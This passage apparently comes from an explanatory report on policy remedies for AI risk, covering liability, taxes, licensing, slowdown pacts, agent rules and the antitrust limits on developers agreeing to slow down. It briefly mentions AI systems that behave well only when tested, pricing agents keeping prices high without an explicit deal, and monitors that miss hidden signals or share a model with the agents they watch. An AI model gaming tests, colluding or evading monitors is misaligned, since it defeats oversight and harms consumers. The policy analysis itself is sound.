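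| Tax on expected harm | Mainly multi-agent, since careless rivals lose their cost advantage | How dangerous each system is before it does any harm | The regulator misjudges the danger, or developers move abroad |
| Licence to train or release | Both: single-system for the tests, multi-agent for the common rule | That a system is safe enough | The system behaves well only in tests, or large companies use the rules to keep others out |
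| Agreement to slow down | Multi-agent | What every party is training, including in secret | A party cheats, an outsider overtakes, or the pact becomes a cartel |
| Published rules for AI agents | Multi-agent | What each agent did and who is responsible for it | Monitors miss hidden signals, or penalties are too small |

*Liability* works well when the damage is limited. In the earlier 11-day pause example, the company ignored $1 billion of possible damage to people who could never recover their losses. If it had to compensate them, it would pause in exactly the cases where the public would want it to. Liability can also make a race safer. In the two-developer race with *t* = 2 and *e* = 1, safety would rise from 0.5 to 1 if the winner had to pay a penalty as large as the prize when its system caused a disaster. A penalty half as large would raise safety to about 0.83.

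These results assume that the company can pay. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at about $1.4 trillion. A company of that size could cover at most a tenth of a $14 trillion disaster, so its owners would have no financial reason to consider the rest. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Four non-profit organisations used the courts differently in November 2026, when they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) from developing or deploying new models, arguing that the companies were endangering the public in breach of the state's unfair competition law. Such an order could prevent harm that no company could pay for, but a judge would have to decide how dangerous future models would be.

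A *tax* has the same difficulty, because the regulator has to estimate the damage in advance. The tax must also reward care. In the example of the 11-day pause, the expected damage to outsiders was $300 million. A flat charge of that amount on every training run would make some runs unprofitable, but it would give a company that went ahead no reason to pause. A charge that fell to zero after the pause would give it a reason, but would require inspectors who can tell whether the pause achieved anything, which is almost as hard as licensing.

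Under a *licensing* system, a developer cannot proceed until it has met a standard. The United States had no such system in November 2026, and the closest federal proposal was much milder. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is fairly easy to check but measures danger poorly, since a better algorithm can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. In November one of the bill's sponsors proposed that it leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but it was not yet clear what form AI legislation would take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

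*Agreements to slow down* address the race most directly, but the country or company that is ahead has to offer the others something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the trailing side gives up a dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. If the prize for winning is large, however, the pact works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

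Trying to keep a rival behind can be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a good chance of winning will gamble on technology it barely understands. It becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. In this model, restricting chip sales to China would reduce the risk if it left China too far behind to compete, but could increase the risk if it left China only slightly behind. Inspections reveal how close the race is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge can lead rivals either to relax or to take more risks.

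*Published rules for AI agents* are useful where the law does not reach. The pricing agents described earlier kept prices high without any way to make a deal. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that two American appeals courts have made liability for pricing software depend on whether it pools competitors' private information. Agents that work separately, each using its own client's data, probably escape liability. A marketplace that wants to stop such agents in the United States may therefore have to write its own rules and penalties. European law is broader, because regulators can act against concerted practices without proving a formal agreement.

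### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover such a slowdown.

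Antitrust law has a sound economic reason for treating agreements between competitors with suspicion. Two sellers can both earn more by agreeing to produce less, and so can two AI developers by agreeing to release in July instead of March. We can't tell a cartel from a safety pact from the companies' payoffs, because the two differ in how they affect everyone else. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission penalized carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The fine was about $1 billion. AI developers who met to set a minimum safety standard could similarly end up agreeing never to exceed it.

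The race models also rely on an argument that American courts have rejected before, that competition itself can be dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, quotes one who thinks this case may prevent the authorities from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another wanted binding regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own. Most of the experts opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance.

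Some lawyers think a slowdown could already be lawful. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies chose their words badly, and would have been in a better position if they had agreed on safety procedures that delayed releases instead of announcing a slowdown.

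Amodei asked in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson objects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are seeking barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules under a waiver.

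Sharing information about threats is legally safer than agreeing on a pace of development. In a 2014 policy statement, the American antitrust authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI, which was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said it needed no waiver for those talks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, two senators proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would not cover an agreement on pace. The proposal reportedly became part of the annual defence bill,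 which was still held up in the Senate in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department reopened this procedure in July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter it had given a company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A favourable letter would therefore give limited assurance to developers planning a slowdown over several years, and it would not stop customers from suing.

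On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them, claiming that the executives' public support for Amodei's proposal amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers don't object if each company decides by itself to slow down. But in a prisoner's dilemma, no company would decide to slow down by itself. The court had not ruled on the claim by mid-November, when Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that a judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants.

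The subscribers also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress limited the pace of development, each developer would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its rivals. American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to solve a coordination problem privately but leaves them free to ask the government to solve it. This restriction is a serious obstacle to coordination if the government wants to win a race of its own.

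### Which remedies need reliable AI?

Liability depends least on technical knowledge of AI, because a court can examine records and witnesses after the harm has happened, though it may still need experts to work out which of several interacting systems caused it. Regulators can enforce a tax or licence based only on computing power with meters and inspectors. To license systems based on safety, they need tests that can distinguish an aligned system from one that has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Researchers who study single systems would have to develop those tests, and until they do, a licensing authority could confidently approve the most dangerous systems.

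A pacing agreement falls somewhere in between. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without AI, which may be enough to enforce a complete halt to large training runs. A limit on how fast systems improve is harder to check, because inspectors would have to understand what thousands of AI agents were doing inside a company and would probably need other AI systems to read the records.

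Rules for AI agents need reliable monitors most, since people can't follow markets in which agents make thousands of deals a minute. If a monitor misses one violation in ten, two monitors that make independent mistakes would together miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model might miss the same one in ten. If the monitors also run on the same model as the agents, they may miss the behaviour that the agents have learned to treat as normal.

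Tests, monitors and inspection methods are therefore worth working on under either model. Technical researchers have to develop them, and treaties, licences and rules for agents can't work without them. They are also likely to be neglected, for the reason Critch gave. Companies will pay for tools that help them find faults in their own products, but have little reason to pay for tools that let a regulator or a rival check their claims. Better monitoring could also lead to risk compensation, if a government allowed more dangerous systems because it trusted a monitor that was only fairly good.
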